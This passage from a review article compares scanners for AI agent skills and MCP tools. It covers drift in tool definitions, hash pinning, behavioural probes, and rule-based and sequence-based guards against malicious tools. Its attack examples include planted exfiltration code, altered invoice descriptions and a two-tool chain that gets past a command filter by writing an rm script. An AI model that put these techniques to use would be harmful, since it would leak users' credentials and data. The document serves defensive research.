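These numbers slightly overstate the scanners' disagreement, because SkillSpector flags many more skills than the others. It flagged 32,856 skills, while static analysis flagged only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434 of those, the overlap would have been 13.5% and kappa about 0.14. It flagged 79% of them, compared with 49% of all skills. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, so a difference in volume doesn't explain their low overlap. They both flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by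 chance.

The pattern becomes clearer when the skills are grouped by ClawScan's verdict:

| Share of skills flagged by | Clean (41,743) | Suspicious (25,504) | Malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners specialise. VirusTotal finds malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector finds skills with too much power or too little disclosure. A SkillSpector flag doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer scored 100 but still got a clean verdict because it openly uses the access it needs. Some malicious verdicts have nothing to do with malware. One went to a browser tool that advertised ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot checks.

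But the judge read the scanners' reports before reaching its verdicts. If its verdicts tend to follow VirusTotal's reports, VirusTotal will appear to be good at finding malicious skills even when it is wrong. SkillSpector's low figure for malicious skills may also be due to missing results. The study counts a missing result as no flag, and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, which could include most of the 206.

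### What two human reviewers found

Scanners can agree and still be wrong, so Xiong and Zhang of Monash University compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. In their June snapshot, 61,990 skills had results from VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model, and the results conflicted for 23,702 of them. The language-model scanner flagged about 22,900 skills, while SkillSpector, the scanner in the earlier study, had flagged 32,856 three weeks before, so it may be a different scanner or may have used different settings.

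So that reviewers would see exactly the files the scanners had seen, Xiong and Zhang kept only the 276 skills whose current version matched an archived copy from March, file by file. From these they drew 180, including at least one for every combination of flags. Two reviewers with seven and five years' experience judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they differed. Their final judgements form the reference standard, the answers treated as correct. The reviewers flagged 69 of the 180 skills.

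The table gives estimates for all 276 skills, with 95% intervals for precision.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% (56.1 to 78.2) | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static analysis | 74.8% (57.3 to 91.9) | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (38.9 to 62.6) | 25.1% | 15.5% |

The intervals for the first two overlap too much to show which is more precise. These precision figures are also far higher than they would be if only malware counted, because the reviewers flagged any definite concern that deserved a person's attention, including risks to privacy or money. The rates in the table imply that about 39% of the 276 skills met that standard, so picking skills at random would have been right about 39% of the time. The lower end of VirusTotal's interval is almost exactly that figure. The comparison is partly unfair to VirusTotal, which looks for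 malware and not for weak privacy safeguards.

More worryingly, the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. The 276 skills exclude any that were new or had changed since March, so they are not a random sample of the registry, and the share on ClawHub as a whole could be quite different.

### Two tests of one scanner

Anyone can run Cisco's Skill Scanner, which is not part of ClawHub's pipeline, through the open-source version of ClawScan. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) demonstrates this on a skill that the security firm Trail of Bits deliberately made malicious. The skill's stated purpose is to summarise a spreadsheet file, but it also prints all the environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. SkillSpector advised caution, while Cisco's scanner found no problems and rated the skill safe.

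One example is weak evidence, but larger tests of Cisco's scanner have produced conflicting results. The scanner caught nearly all the malicious skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), but it also flagged more than half of the benign ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it flagged almost nothing.

| | Truong-Le and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
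|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 80, from two collections | 839, of which 728 came from one collection |
| Benign skills | 60 | 545 |
| Material scanned | The skills with their code | Only the main instruction file |
| Counts as a flag | Any alert | A high or critical alert |
| Recall | 0.91 (73 of 80) | 0.025 (21 of 839) |
| False positive rate | 0.55 (33 of 60) | 0.011 (6 of 545) |

Neither test used the scanner's optional language model for these results. The tests differed in corpus, material and threshold, and neither paper varied these one at a time. The papers' other results still give some idea of how much each factor matters.

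Truong-Le and colleagues chose their threshold on a separate set of 560 skills, where flagging a skill for any alert gave the best balance. But benign and malicious skills both had a median of one alert. Requiring two would have reduced recall to below half and the false positive rate to below a quarter. Wang and colleagues tried a looser threshold on their full benchmark of 9,740 skills. Counting medium alerts as well raised recall from 0.064 to 0.127, still far below 0.91, and raised the false positive rate from 0.008 to 0.025.

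The corpus matters too, since recall was 0.064 on the full benchmark but only 0.025 on the three collections in the table's test. Most of the malicious skills in those three collections came from SkillHarm, which was made by planting harmful instructions in existing skills. But the corpus cannot explain the whole difference between the two papers' results, because both used skills from MalSkillBench. Half of the malicious skills that Truong-Le and colleagues gathered came from MalSkillBench, and Cisco's scanner missed only seven malicious skills in total, so it must have caught most of the MalSkillBench skills in their test. In the full benchmark of Wang and colleagues, MalSkillBench supplied about 3,400 of the 7,505 malicious skills. Even if every malicious skill the scanner caught at the looser threshold had come from MalSkillBench, it would have caught only 28% of those 3,400.

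Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Wang and colleagues gave every scanner only a copy of `SKILL.md`, the file with the skill's instructions. Cisco's scanner also inspects code, but this test included no separate code files. The researchers also ran it with an older version of one software library than it requires, which may have reduced its detections.

SkillSpector's results also suggest that detection depends on which files the scanner reads. With its language model turned off and only `SKILL.md` to read, it blocked none of the 839 malicious skills. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran it without the language model on whole folders at the small company Workloft. It blocked nine of the ten malicious skills they had written and planted. It also raised 276 high or critical findings on the skills, plugins and settings they already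 had or were considering, none of which was malicious. Ten attacks are a weak test, though, and Workloft blocked skills at a lower severity level than the test on the 839 skills did.

In both tests of Cisco's scanner, a flag was only weak evidence that a skill was malicious. Malicious skills were 1.7 times as likely as benign ones to be flagged in the first test and 2.3 times as likely in the second. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At the first test's rates, the scanner would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag about 5,400 benign skills. At the second test's rates, it would catch two or three and wrongly flag about 110. Either way, only about 2% of flagged skills would be malicious, so changing the threshold mostly changes the number of flags to review.

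Other methods have the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in skills. On collections not seen in training, it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, compared with 9.4% for collections it had trained on. When Truong-Le and colleagues turned on the language model in Cisco's scanner, using a small model with eight billion parameters, the results got worse, with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.67. A stronger model might do better.

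Running the skill helped more. Truong-Le and colleagues had an agent try out each skill in a sealed environment, where it skipped dangerous steps and recorded them. A group of language models then judged the skill. Given only the skill's contents, the models caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. When they also had the record of the run and the results of a static scan, they caught 68 and wrongly flagged five. In the registry of 10,000 skills, precision would rise to about 9%. But the judging alone took a median of 109 seconds per skill on a cluster of eight graphics processors, so one such cluster would need about 12 weeks to judge 67,453 skills once.

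### Different risks, or unreliable measurements?

Koc and colleagues treat the scanners' disagreement as useful. If each scanner covers a different risk, a registry that drops one will miss that risk, so it should keep several and show users the evidence from each. Xiong and Zhang draw a more cautious conclusion from similar data. The scanners apply different rules to different features, so a flag from only one could be a real problem that the others cannot detect or a mistake, and low overlap alone does not show which.

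The scanners look for different things, as their designs and the examples above show, but together they may still not cover the risks well. They would do so only if each scanner's separate flags were right often enough to justify checking them, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. By the reviewers' standard, VirusTotal's flags were barely more accurate than random picks, and all three scanners missed many skills that the reviewers would have flagged. Until better data exist, a registry has good reason to treat a single flag as a prompt to review the skill rather than as grounds to block it. A clean verdict also calls for caution, because a harmless skill can still tell an agent to do something that its owner's rules forbid.

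Settling the question would take human judgements on a larger and more varied set of skills. Reviewers would need each skill's complete files, in the version that was scanned, and a record of what the skill does when it runs. They would also have to label each kind of risk separately. A single yes-or-no label would treat a skill that steals passwords the same as one with a vague privacy notice, and it would not show whether VirusTotal missed malware or was not designed to detect the problem. Separate labels would let researchers check whether the skills that only SkillSpector flags have too much power, and whether those that only VirusTotal flags contain malware.

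Koc and colleagues propose such labels for a later version of their data, along with figures on how often the reviewers disagree, but they have not committed to producing them. The sample would have to include extra skills from rare groups, such as those that all three scanners flagged, because a random sample of 1,000 skills would contain only about three that ClawScan had classified as malicious.

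## A census of the public MCP registry: tools that change under the same name

A scan result applies only to the version scanned. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examines how often servers change after publication, using a copy of the entire public MCP registry from August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest about eleven months old. One part of the study compares successive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one version. The other looks for security weaknesses in the 14,353 servers whose source code was available on GitHub. It excludes the rest, most of which had no working link to a public repository, instead of counting them as clean.

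### How often servers change

A version record can contain the packages to install, the endpoint (the web address of a remote server) and a short description of the server. Kraishan compared these three fields across 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions. A change counts as silent if the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or the destination changes.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
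|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or endpoints | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Endpoint moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

These shares exclude the majority of servers, which had published only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed what they advertise. Most of the silent changes are fairly minor. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description, which the registry limits to 100 characters. A corrected typo presumably counts as much as a new purpose.

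The 370 redirected endpoints are more worrying. Each server keeps its name, but agents that follow the new record send their data to a different machine, and the protocol has no step that notifies the user. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves was malicious and expects that most were routine migrations, but the record does not show whether a move was a migration or a takeover.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Many users will install a server later than that, so the figure probably reflects developers' early corrections more than the risk of changes after approval. Bharti (2026) gives a better idea of that risk in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, which followed the same registry for 89 days and recorded 19,099 servers. Three quarters of the servers observed long enough never changed their record, and the busiest 5% produced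 61% of all changes. Over 30 days, about 12% of servers changed something in their record and 3.3% changed their description. New servers changed most. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 7 in the last.

### Why the registry has no record of a changed tool

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. A client gets the definitions from the server, through `tools/list`. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a version's record can't be changed after publication, so any change to the information in the registry comes with a new version number. But a remote server's tools can change without a new version number. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, where a developer rewrites a tool's description to request unpaid invoices, the registry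 record could stay the same.

Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from source code, but from a single snapshot, with no earlier set for comparison. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared definitions over time for a different collection of servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Tool definitions seem to change often, although the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

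### Drift as a warning sign

Kraishan could scan the code of 6,699 of the servers with several versions. Among these, servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding that stable servers had (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). The odds are the probability of having such a finding divided by the probability of not having one. If 10% of the stable servers had one, their odds would be 1 to 9, and an odds ratio of 2.96 would imply about 25% among the drifting servers, which is 2.5 times the probability rather than three times.

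The association is clear, but it does not show that drift makes a server unsafe or that the changes were harmful. The findings are weaknesses in the code, mostly a lack of authentication for connections to the server. Kraishan favors the explanation that careless development causes both the drift and the weaknesses. Age and size could also explain part of the association. Older servers and those with more code had more findings, older servers have had more time to change, and the odds ratio does not adjust for age or size.

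Silent drift is still useful for deciding which servers to examine first, since anyone can see it in the registry without reading code. Popularity is a poor substitute, because a server's number of GitHub stars was unrelated to its number of findings, although popular servers did somewhat better than others of the same age and size.

### From 11.1% to 7.6%

Kraishan's scanner searched for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of weakness. It reported a high-severity finding on 1,599 of the 14,353 servers, or 11.1%. To estimate how many findings were real, Kraishan checked 42 from each of seven classes by hand and counted undecidable cases as false positives. The eighth class, tool poisoning, had no findings to check.

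| Weakness | Severity | Real findings out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | Low | 39 | 0.93 |
| Token passthrough | High | 33 | 0.79 |
| Unauthenticated network exposure | High | 30 | 0.71 |
| Unvalidated outbound fetch | Medium | 30 | 0.71 |
| Insecure secrets | Medium | 16 | 0.38 |
| Ambient authority (overly broad access) | Medium | 10 | 0.24 |
| Command injection | High | 7 | 0.17 |

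An unpinned dependency is a package that the server needs but whose exact version the developer has not specified. A single line of a file is enough to recognise one. Command injection is harder to detect because it depends on whether a stranger's text can reach a command line, and pattern matching cannot trace that text through the program.

Overall, 165 of the 294 findings were real, a pooled precision of 0.56. That figure gives every class equal weight, though exposure is by far the most common. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged for it raises the precision to about 0.68.

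The correction multiplies the number of servers flagged in each high-severity class by the precision for that class:

- Network exposure: 1,373 × 30/42 = 981
- Token passthrough, where a server forwards a caller's credentials to another service: 98 × 33/42 = 77
- Command injection: 152 × 7/42 = 25

The total is 1,083 servers, or 7.55% of those scanned (Kraishan gives roughly 7.6%). Very few servers fall into more than one of these classes, so double counting has little effect. The uncertainty in the precision matters more, since the 95% interval for exposure alone runs from 5.4% to 7.9% and only one person did the labelling.

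The correction removes false alarms but does not account for problems the scanner missed. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found a real token passthrough in two of them, or 1.7%. The average repository contributed 19 files, so if missed problems were spread evenly, about 27% of repositories would contain one. They probably cluster in fewer repositories, and two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true share of servers with serious weaknesses could be well above 7.6%.

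The failure to find any tool poisoning also needs to be read with caution. If the scanner could recognise every case, finding none in 14,353 servers would put the true rate below about 0.03%. But the study had no findings to label, so it could not test whether the scanner's patterns catch poisoned tools. The pattern scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested missed more than half of their attacks.

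### Confirming findings in a sandbox

Reading flagged code does not prove that an attack works. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by running them, using a system called SCAN-MCP. A language model reads the code behind each tool and proposes ways to misuse it, alone or with other tools on the same server. For each proposal that passes a set of filters, the model lists the calls to make and an effect they should have, such as creating a new file. An analyst then makes the calls in an isolated virtual machine and confirms the finding only if the predicted effect occurs.

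The analysts confirmed 124 of 150 reports, or 82.7% (95% interval 76.7% to 88.7%), on a sample of 100 servers chosen to reflect the mix of sources and programming languages. On the same sample, they confirmed 27 of 141 reports, or 19%, from Semgrep, a scanner that applies fixed rules to code.

Nineteen of SCAN-MCP's confirmed findings involved a chain of tools. In one example, one tool runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, and another tool writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a script containing `rm`, then use the first to run it. None of the 19 attacks worked when the analysts tried the last tool in each chain alone.

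The 82.7% is not directly comparable with the census's 0.56, because the two scanners look for different weaknesses and Zha and colleagues collected their servers between April and July 2025, before the registry's first records. The filters that raise SCAN-MCP's precision also discard some correct reports. Without them, it produced 519 reports, of which the analysts confirmed 168, so the full version missed at least 44 real problems.

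SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 unconfirmed reports across all 10,121 servers in the collection. Servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of the tool-chain reports in the full collection but none in the sample, so the precision measured on the sample may not apply to those servers.

### Pinning an approved definition

Even a confirmed finding describes the code as it was on the day of the scan. Pinning ties an approval to the exact definition that the reviewer saw, using a hash. It works as follows:

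1. The client requests the server's tool definitions, and a reviewer reads and approves them.
2. The client puts each definition into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, and calculates its hash. It stores the hash and the full text.
3. Whenever the server lists its tools, the client calculates the hashes again before the model receives any definition.
4. If a tool's hash matches, the client lets the definition through. If it differs, or the tool is new, the client holds the tool back and shows the reviewer the old and new text.
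5. If the reviewer accepts the change, the client stores the new hash in place of the old one.

In the invoice scenario, the altered description would fail the comparison in step 4, so the reviewer would see the request for thirty unpaid invoices before any agent acted on it. But when the threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) came out in March, clients did not warn users about changed definitions.

Developers can build the check with Vercel's AI SDK, a library for AI applications. It includes one function that hashes tool definitions and another that lists added, removed and changed tools. According to the source code published by the security company Socket, the developer must store the approved hashes and decide what happens when one changes. An application could therefore detect a change and still let the agent use the tool.

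The choice of fields to hash is just as important. Vercel's function covers the description, the input schema and the title. The basic version in FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting* covers the name, version and input schema. It leaves developers to add the description, and without it the check would miss the invoice attack.

A changed hash does not show why the text changed. Bharti notes that the publisher may have fixed a problem, changed the branding or tried to evade a scanner. In Bharti's data, 34 of 781 apparent changes came only from the handling of blank spaces, which is why step 2 needs a standard form. The remaining changes need a reviewer. If a company's 200 tools changed as often as those in *MCPEvol-Bench*, developers would eventually modify about 65 of them.

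Checking only the servers whose descriptions have changed most often would miss most later changes. When Bharti selected the 5% of servers with the most past description changes, they included only about a fifth of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by. Bharti recommends repeating a scan as soon as the hash of the scanned text changes, and also scanning the whole registry regularly. Scanning it weekly would mean about 2,700 scans a day.

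### What a hash cannot detect

A hash of the definition covers only the text that the server sends about its tools. Several kinds of change leave that text alone:

| Change | Hash of the definition | A check that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint moves to another host | Same, if the new host lists identical tools | Store the approved host name |
| The package on the user's machine changes | Same | Hash the package too |
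| A library that the package uses changes | Same | Fix the version of every library |
| The code on a remote server changes | Same | Repeat test calls with known answers |

Kraishan recommends the first two checks for clients. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign their definitions and include a hash of the interface to the system behind the tool. Changing that interface would then require new approval, but a provider could still alter the code behind it without changing the hash.

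In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check a tool's behaviour instead. When a company approves the tool, their program records its answers to as many as 512 test inputs. Later, it repeats a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the answers, ignoring details such as timestamps. If a change affects a share *p* of the inputs and any mismatch raises an alarm, the chance that *m* test calls detect it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With 32 calls, the chance of detecting a change that affects 5% of inputs is 81%. But 32 calls would have a 1.6% chance of detecting new code in `check_bank_details` that gave a false answer for only one supplier in 2,000.

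Chen and colleagues tried the method with an agent on 16 tasks, replacing tools with versions that had the same definitions but returned altered values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the method and in 9 with it. The errors in those 9 tasks all came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the change. The benchmark scored every task as a success with and without the method, so task success alone would not have revealed the wrong values.

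They also repeated test calls to 59 real tools for eleven weeks. The answers from seven tools changed even though the servers' version numbers were fixed. Three were weather tools with updated content, and three returned differently worded errors after a reinstall brought in another version of a library. The seventh, which recommends documentation pages, changed with no new version recorded. None of these changes was evidence of malice, but a company would still have to investigate the alarms they set off.

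Test calls also have to be safe to repeat, and they check only the answers. The bank-details service could keep answering correctly while copying every invoice it received to a stranger, and its definition and answers would still match the approved ones. A company that cannot inspect the service can only limit what its agents send to it.

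## ToolGuardian: turning evidence about a tool into rules

To limit what agents send to a tool, a company needs to know what the tool actually does and needs rules that use this knowledge. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system that turns evidence about a tool into short machine-readable facts and applies logical rules to them. It does this when the company decides whether to admit the tool and again at each call.

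### Why a description is weak evidence

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) inserted harmful code into 5,727 real tools while keeping each tool's interface and ordinary function. The code did one of 13 things, such as sending the tool's arguments to an attacker, deleting files or tying up the processor. The researchers ran 130 of the altered tools, and all of them did their advertised job while carrying out the attack. When commercial language models wrote the harmful code, each working example cost between one and three US cents.

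Someone who reads only the description cannot tell an altered tool from the original, because the text is the same. A rule based only on descriptions will therefore reject both or neither.

Scanners that read a tool's code have more evidence to work with, but Hu and colleagues found that six of them did poorly. VirusTotal missed nearly every altered tool. At least one of the six flagged about 92% of the altered tools, but at least one also flagged about 66% of the code repositories of unaltered tools. Two of the researchers examined 200 of the flagged unaltered tools and found nothing malicious. Cisco's MCP Scanner, a different program from its Skill Scanner, flagged under 1% of the unaltered repositories but caught only about 37% of the altered tools. It missed every tool that inserted false records into a database.

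Hu and colleagues suggest looking for differences between a tool's description and what its code does, but such differences are common and often innocent. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* reports mismatches in 1,907 of 17,030 tools, and 35% of servers had at least one. In more than a third of the mismatches, the description listed functions the code lacked. About a quarter were undeclared side effects, such as a weather tool saving the user's city and reporting the query to an analytics service. Reviewers checked by hand 200 tools that the paper's detection program had judged consistent and found five mismatches, so the program probably missed nearly 400 more in the full collection.

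Rejecting every tool with a mismatch would therefore remove many useful ones, so a mismatch is a reason to look more closely at a tool. ToolGuardian records the mismatch as a fact and uses its rules to decide what to do.

### Four levels of evidence

ToolGuardian collects evidence at four levels, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Level | Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
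| Description | The tool's documentation | What the developer claims | The developer may leave things out |
| System calls | The running program's requests to the operating system | File access, network connections, new processes | The purpose of a connection stays unclear |
| Observed effects | A trial run with sample inputs and imitation services | What the tool reads, sends and changes | The trial may not trigger the harmful behaviour |
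| Source code | Analysis without running the tool | Hidden branches and built-in web addresses | The tool may never use the code in question |

One of the malicious tools in the experiment converts PDF files to text and secretly sends their contents over the network. The facts about such a tool might look like this:

```
accesses_data(pdf_converter, documents).
capability(pdf_converter, network_access).
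effect_mismatch(pdf_converter, undeclared_network_access).
```

A company often cannot get all four levels. Source code is usually unavailable for remote servers, and many tools won't run without accounts or special set-up. In *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), Tan, Hao and colleagues completed even a shallow trial run for only 35 of 100 repositories. Code analysis can also miss problems when the source is available. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a code analyser caught only two of nine deliberately vulnerable servers because it could not parse the JavaScript of the other seven. Trial runs caught all nine.

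### From facts to a decision

ToolGuardian's main version uses answer set programming, a way of writing a program as facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. For example:

```
reject(T) :- reads(T, credentials), sends(T, outside), not trusted(T).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `T` stands for any tool. The rule rejects a tool that reads credentials and sends data outside, unless the rules and facts establish that the tool is trusted. A program called a solver combines the rules with the facts to find an answer set, which is a set of conclusions that satisfies every rule and contains only what the rules and facts support. A rule as simple as this one produces exactly one answer set, so the same facts always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can trace which rule produced it.

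Here, `not trusted(T)` means only that the solver cannot derive that the tool is trusted, so a tool nobody has assessed counts as untrusted. Missing evidence can also help an attacker. If the trial run never triggers the tool's network request, there may be no `sends` fact, and without one the rule will not reject the tool.

When vetting a tool, ToolGuardian can reject it, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a warning or admit it freely. At runtime, it allows or blocks a call based on the facts about the tool and a profile of what the current task permits. Policy engines such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also check a policy before every call.

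### Two permitted calls and a forbidden sequence

Suppose the accounts agent has to find out why last night's payments failed. The task allows it to read the payment program's settings, which include the key to the company's bank account, and to look up error codes on the web. It uses a different tool for each. The rule above doesn't reject either tool, because one reads credentials and the other sends data outside, but neither does both.

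A simplified version of ToolGuardian's rule on combinations covers the pair, with `I` and `J` standing for two calls in the same task:

```
block(J) :- before(I, J), reads(I, credentials), sends(J, outside),
            not flow_allowed(I, J).
```

1. The agent asks to read the settings. The task permits this and there is no earlier call, so ToolGuardian allows it. The facts now include `reads(call1, credentials)`.
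2. The agent asks to send a web request. The task permits web requests, so the call passes the check on single calls. But the agent has already read a credential, this call sends data outside, and there is no exception for the pair. The solver derives `block(call2)`, and the request is not sent.

If the agent had looked up the error code first, both calls would have gone through. Ravindran and Deochake work through a similar case, in which an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub.

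The rule depends only on the order of the calls, not their contents, so it would block the web request even if the request contained only an error code. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why this kind of rule has to be so broad. Schneider proved that a monitor which sees only a program's steps so far can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite step. "No secret may leak" is not such a rule, because whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. A monitor can enforce only something stricter, such as one of Schneider's examples, which bans a program from sending any messages after it reads a file.

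The stricter rule also blocks some legitimate work. To log in to the bank, the agent must read the key and then contact an outside service, so someone has to write a `flow_allowed` exception for that pair. The exception has to cover every service the agent needs for its job, but if it covers too many, the key can leak through it.

### Results for 16 tools

Ravindran and Deochake tested vetting on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, which they had made from real open-source tools without changing the descriptions. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

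F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when a detector makes no mistakes and low if either precision or recall is low. Each row of the table adds one kind of evidence to the evidence used in the row above.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.56 |
| System calls added | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.77 |
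| Observed effects added | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.86 |
| Source code added | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.82 |

In the third row, precision is 6/6 and recall is 6/8, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.86.

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones. Rejecting all 16 tools would have given a higher F1, 0.67. Adding system calls raised F1 only because the rules stopped rejecting harmless tools; they still rejected five malicious ones. But the rules now restricted the other three malicious tools, which they had admitted without restrictions when they used only descriptions.

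Source code lowered the score because it shows what a tool could do, even if the tool never does it. One of the two harmless tools rejected at this level lets an agent control a computer's terminal. The tool's code can start other programs, run commands and scripts, and capture the screen. An attacker would want all of these abilities, but so would an administrator, and the rules could not distinguish an attacker's tool from an administrator's.

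The drop in F1 from 0.86 to 0.82 depends on very few tools. With source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but wrongly rejected two harmless ones. If they had wrongly rejected only one, F1 would have been 0.88 and source code would have appeared to help.

In their test on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, Truong-Le and colleagues also gave the language models that judged the skills each kind of evidence separately:

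| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static scan | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
| Contents and trial run | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

Here too, watching the tool run helped most. A static scan alone made the judge too lenient, whereas source code had made ToolGuardian's rules too strict. Combined with the trial run, the scan helped catch five more malicious skills without adding false alarms. Source analysis can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the judge or the rules use it.

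F1 also does not show how often ToolGuardian restricts harmless tools, because the scoring counts restricted admission as admission, and so as a success for these tools. The rules did not admit any harmless tool without restrictions at any level of evidence. With system calls, and again with observed effects, they restricted all eight, including a simple weather lookup. With observed effects, two malicious tools received the same verdict as the eight harmless ones, so a company could not tell from the verdict which two of the ten restricted tools were dangerous.

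### Rules, risk scores and a language model

Ravindran and Deochake built two other versions of ToolGuardian that use the same facts. The heuristic version is ordinary code that adds up risk scores and compares them with thresholds. The other version gives the facts and written instructions to a language model, gpt-oss-120b.

| F1 at vetting | Description | System calls added | Observed effects added | Source code added |
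|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Heuristic | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Language model | Undefined | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The language model rejected no tools when it had only their descriptions, so its precision and F1 are undefined, but it did attach warnings to five malicious tools. With source code, the heuristic rejected all eight malicious tools but also five of the harmless ones. All three versions tied at the best level.

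The logical rules were no more accurate than the language model, so the main reasons to use them are that they are consistent and easy to audit. Consistency also means that a wrong rule will give the same wrong answer every time. The solver takes very little time to run, whereas the language model processed about 3,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each runtime decision. Most of the work in the logical version is writing and testing the rules and exceptions.

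### How much a perfect runtime score is worth

The runtime test had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several. All three versions decided every scenario correctly. Ravindran and Deochake then weakened the heuristic and the language model's instructions to find out which parts mattered, but did not do the same with the logical rules.

The published error counts imply that 14 of the scenarios called for refusal and six for approval. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical system that refuses everything.

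| Version | Dangerous scenarios blocked | Harmless scenarios allowed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three complete versions | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Heuristic without rules on combinations | 10 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Heuristic simplified further | 8 of 14 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Language model without explicit rules | 13 of 14 | 2 of 6 | 0.84 |
| Refuse everything | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 0.82 |

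Without its rules on combinations, the heuristic still decided all twelve single-call scenarios correctly but allowed four dangerous workflows that its checks on single calls did not catch. Given the same facts as before but no explicit rules, the language model refused four of the six harmless scenarios. Its F1 of 0.84 is barely higher than the score for refusing everything, so F1 is a weak measure when most of the cases are dangerous.

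The perfect score is weak evidence of how ToolGuardian would perform in a company. Even if the 20 scenarios were a random sample of real work, 20 correct decisions would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Only six of the scenarios involved harmless work, so the rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 39%. Ravindran and Deochake instead designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they acknowledge that the result mainly confirms that the program follows its specification. The workflows were also short, while a real agent may read a file at the start of a task and send a summary of it fifty calls later.

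### Sequence rules in a larger test

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sequence rules on many more attacks. In their system, a language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy might require the agent to read the invoices first, then allow a payment only to Acme and only for an amount listed on one of those invoices.

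The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any way to carry out the attack. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a language model also wrote for each task.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked by Sapien | Blocked by a list of permitted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, mostly short tasks | 949 | 93% to 95% | 83% to 87% |
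| Toolathlon, longer tasks | 212 | 65% | 32% |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sapien also checks the arguments of each call, so the order of calls accounts for only part of its advantage. On the longer tasks, the policy still allowed about a third of the attacks.

The restrictions slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data that the policy's author had not seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

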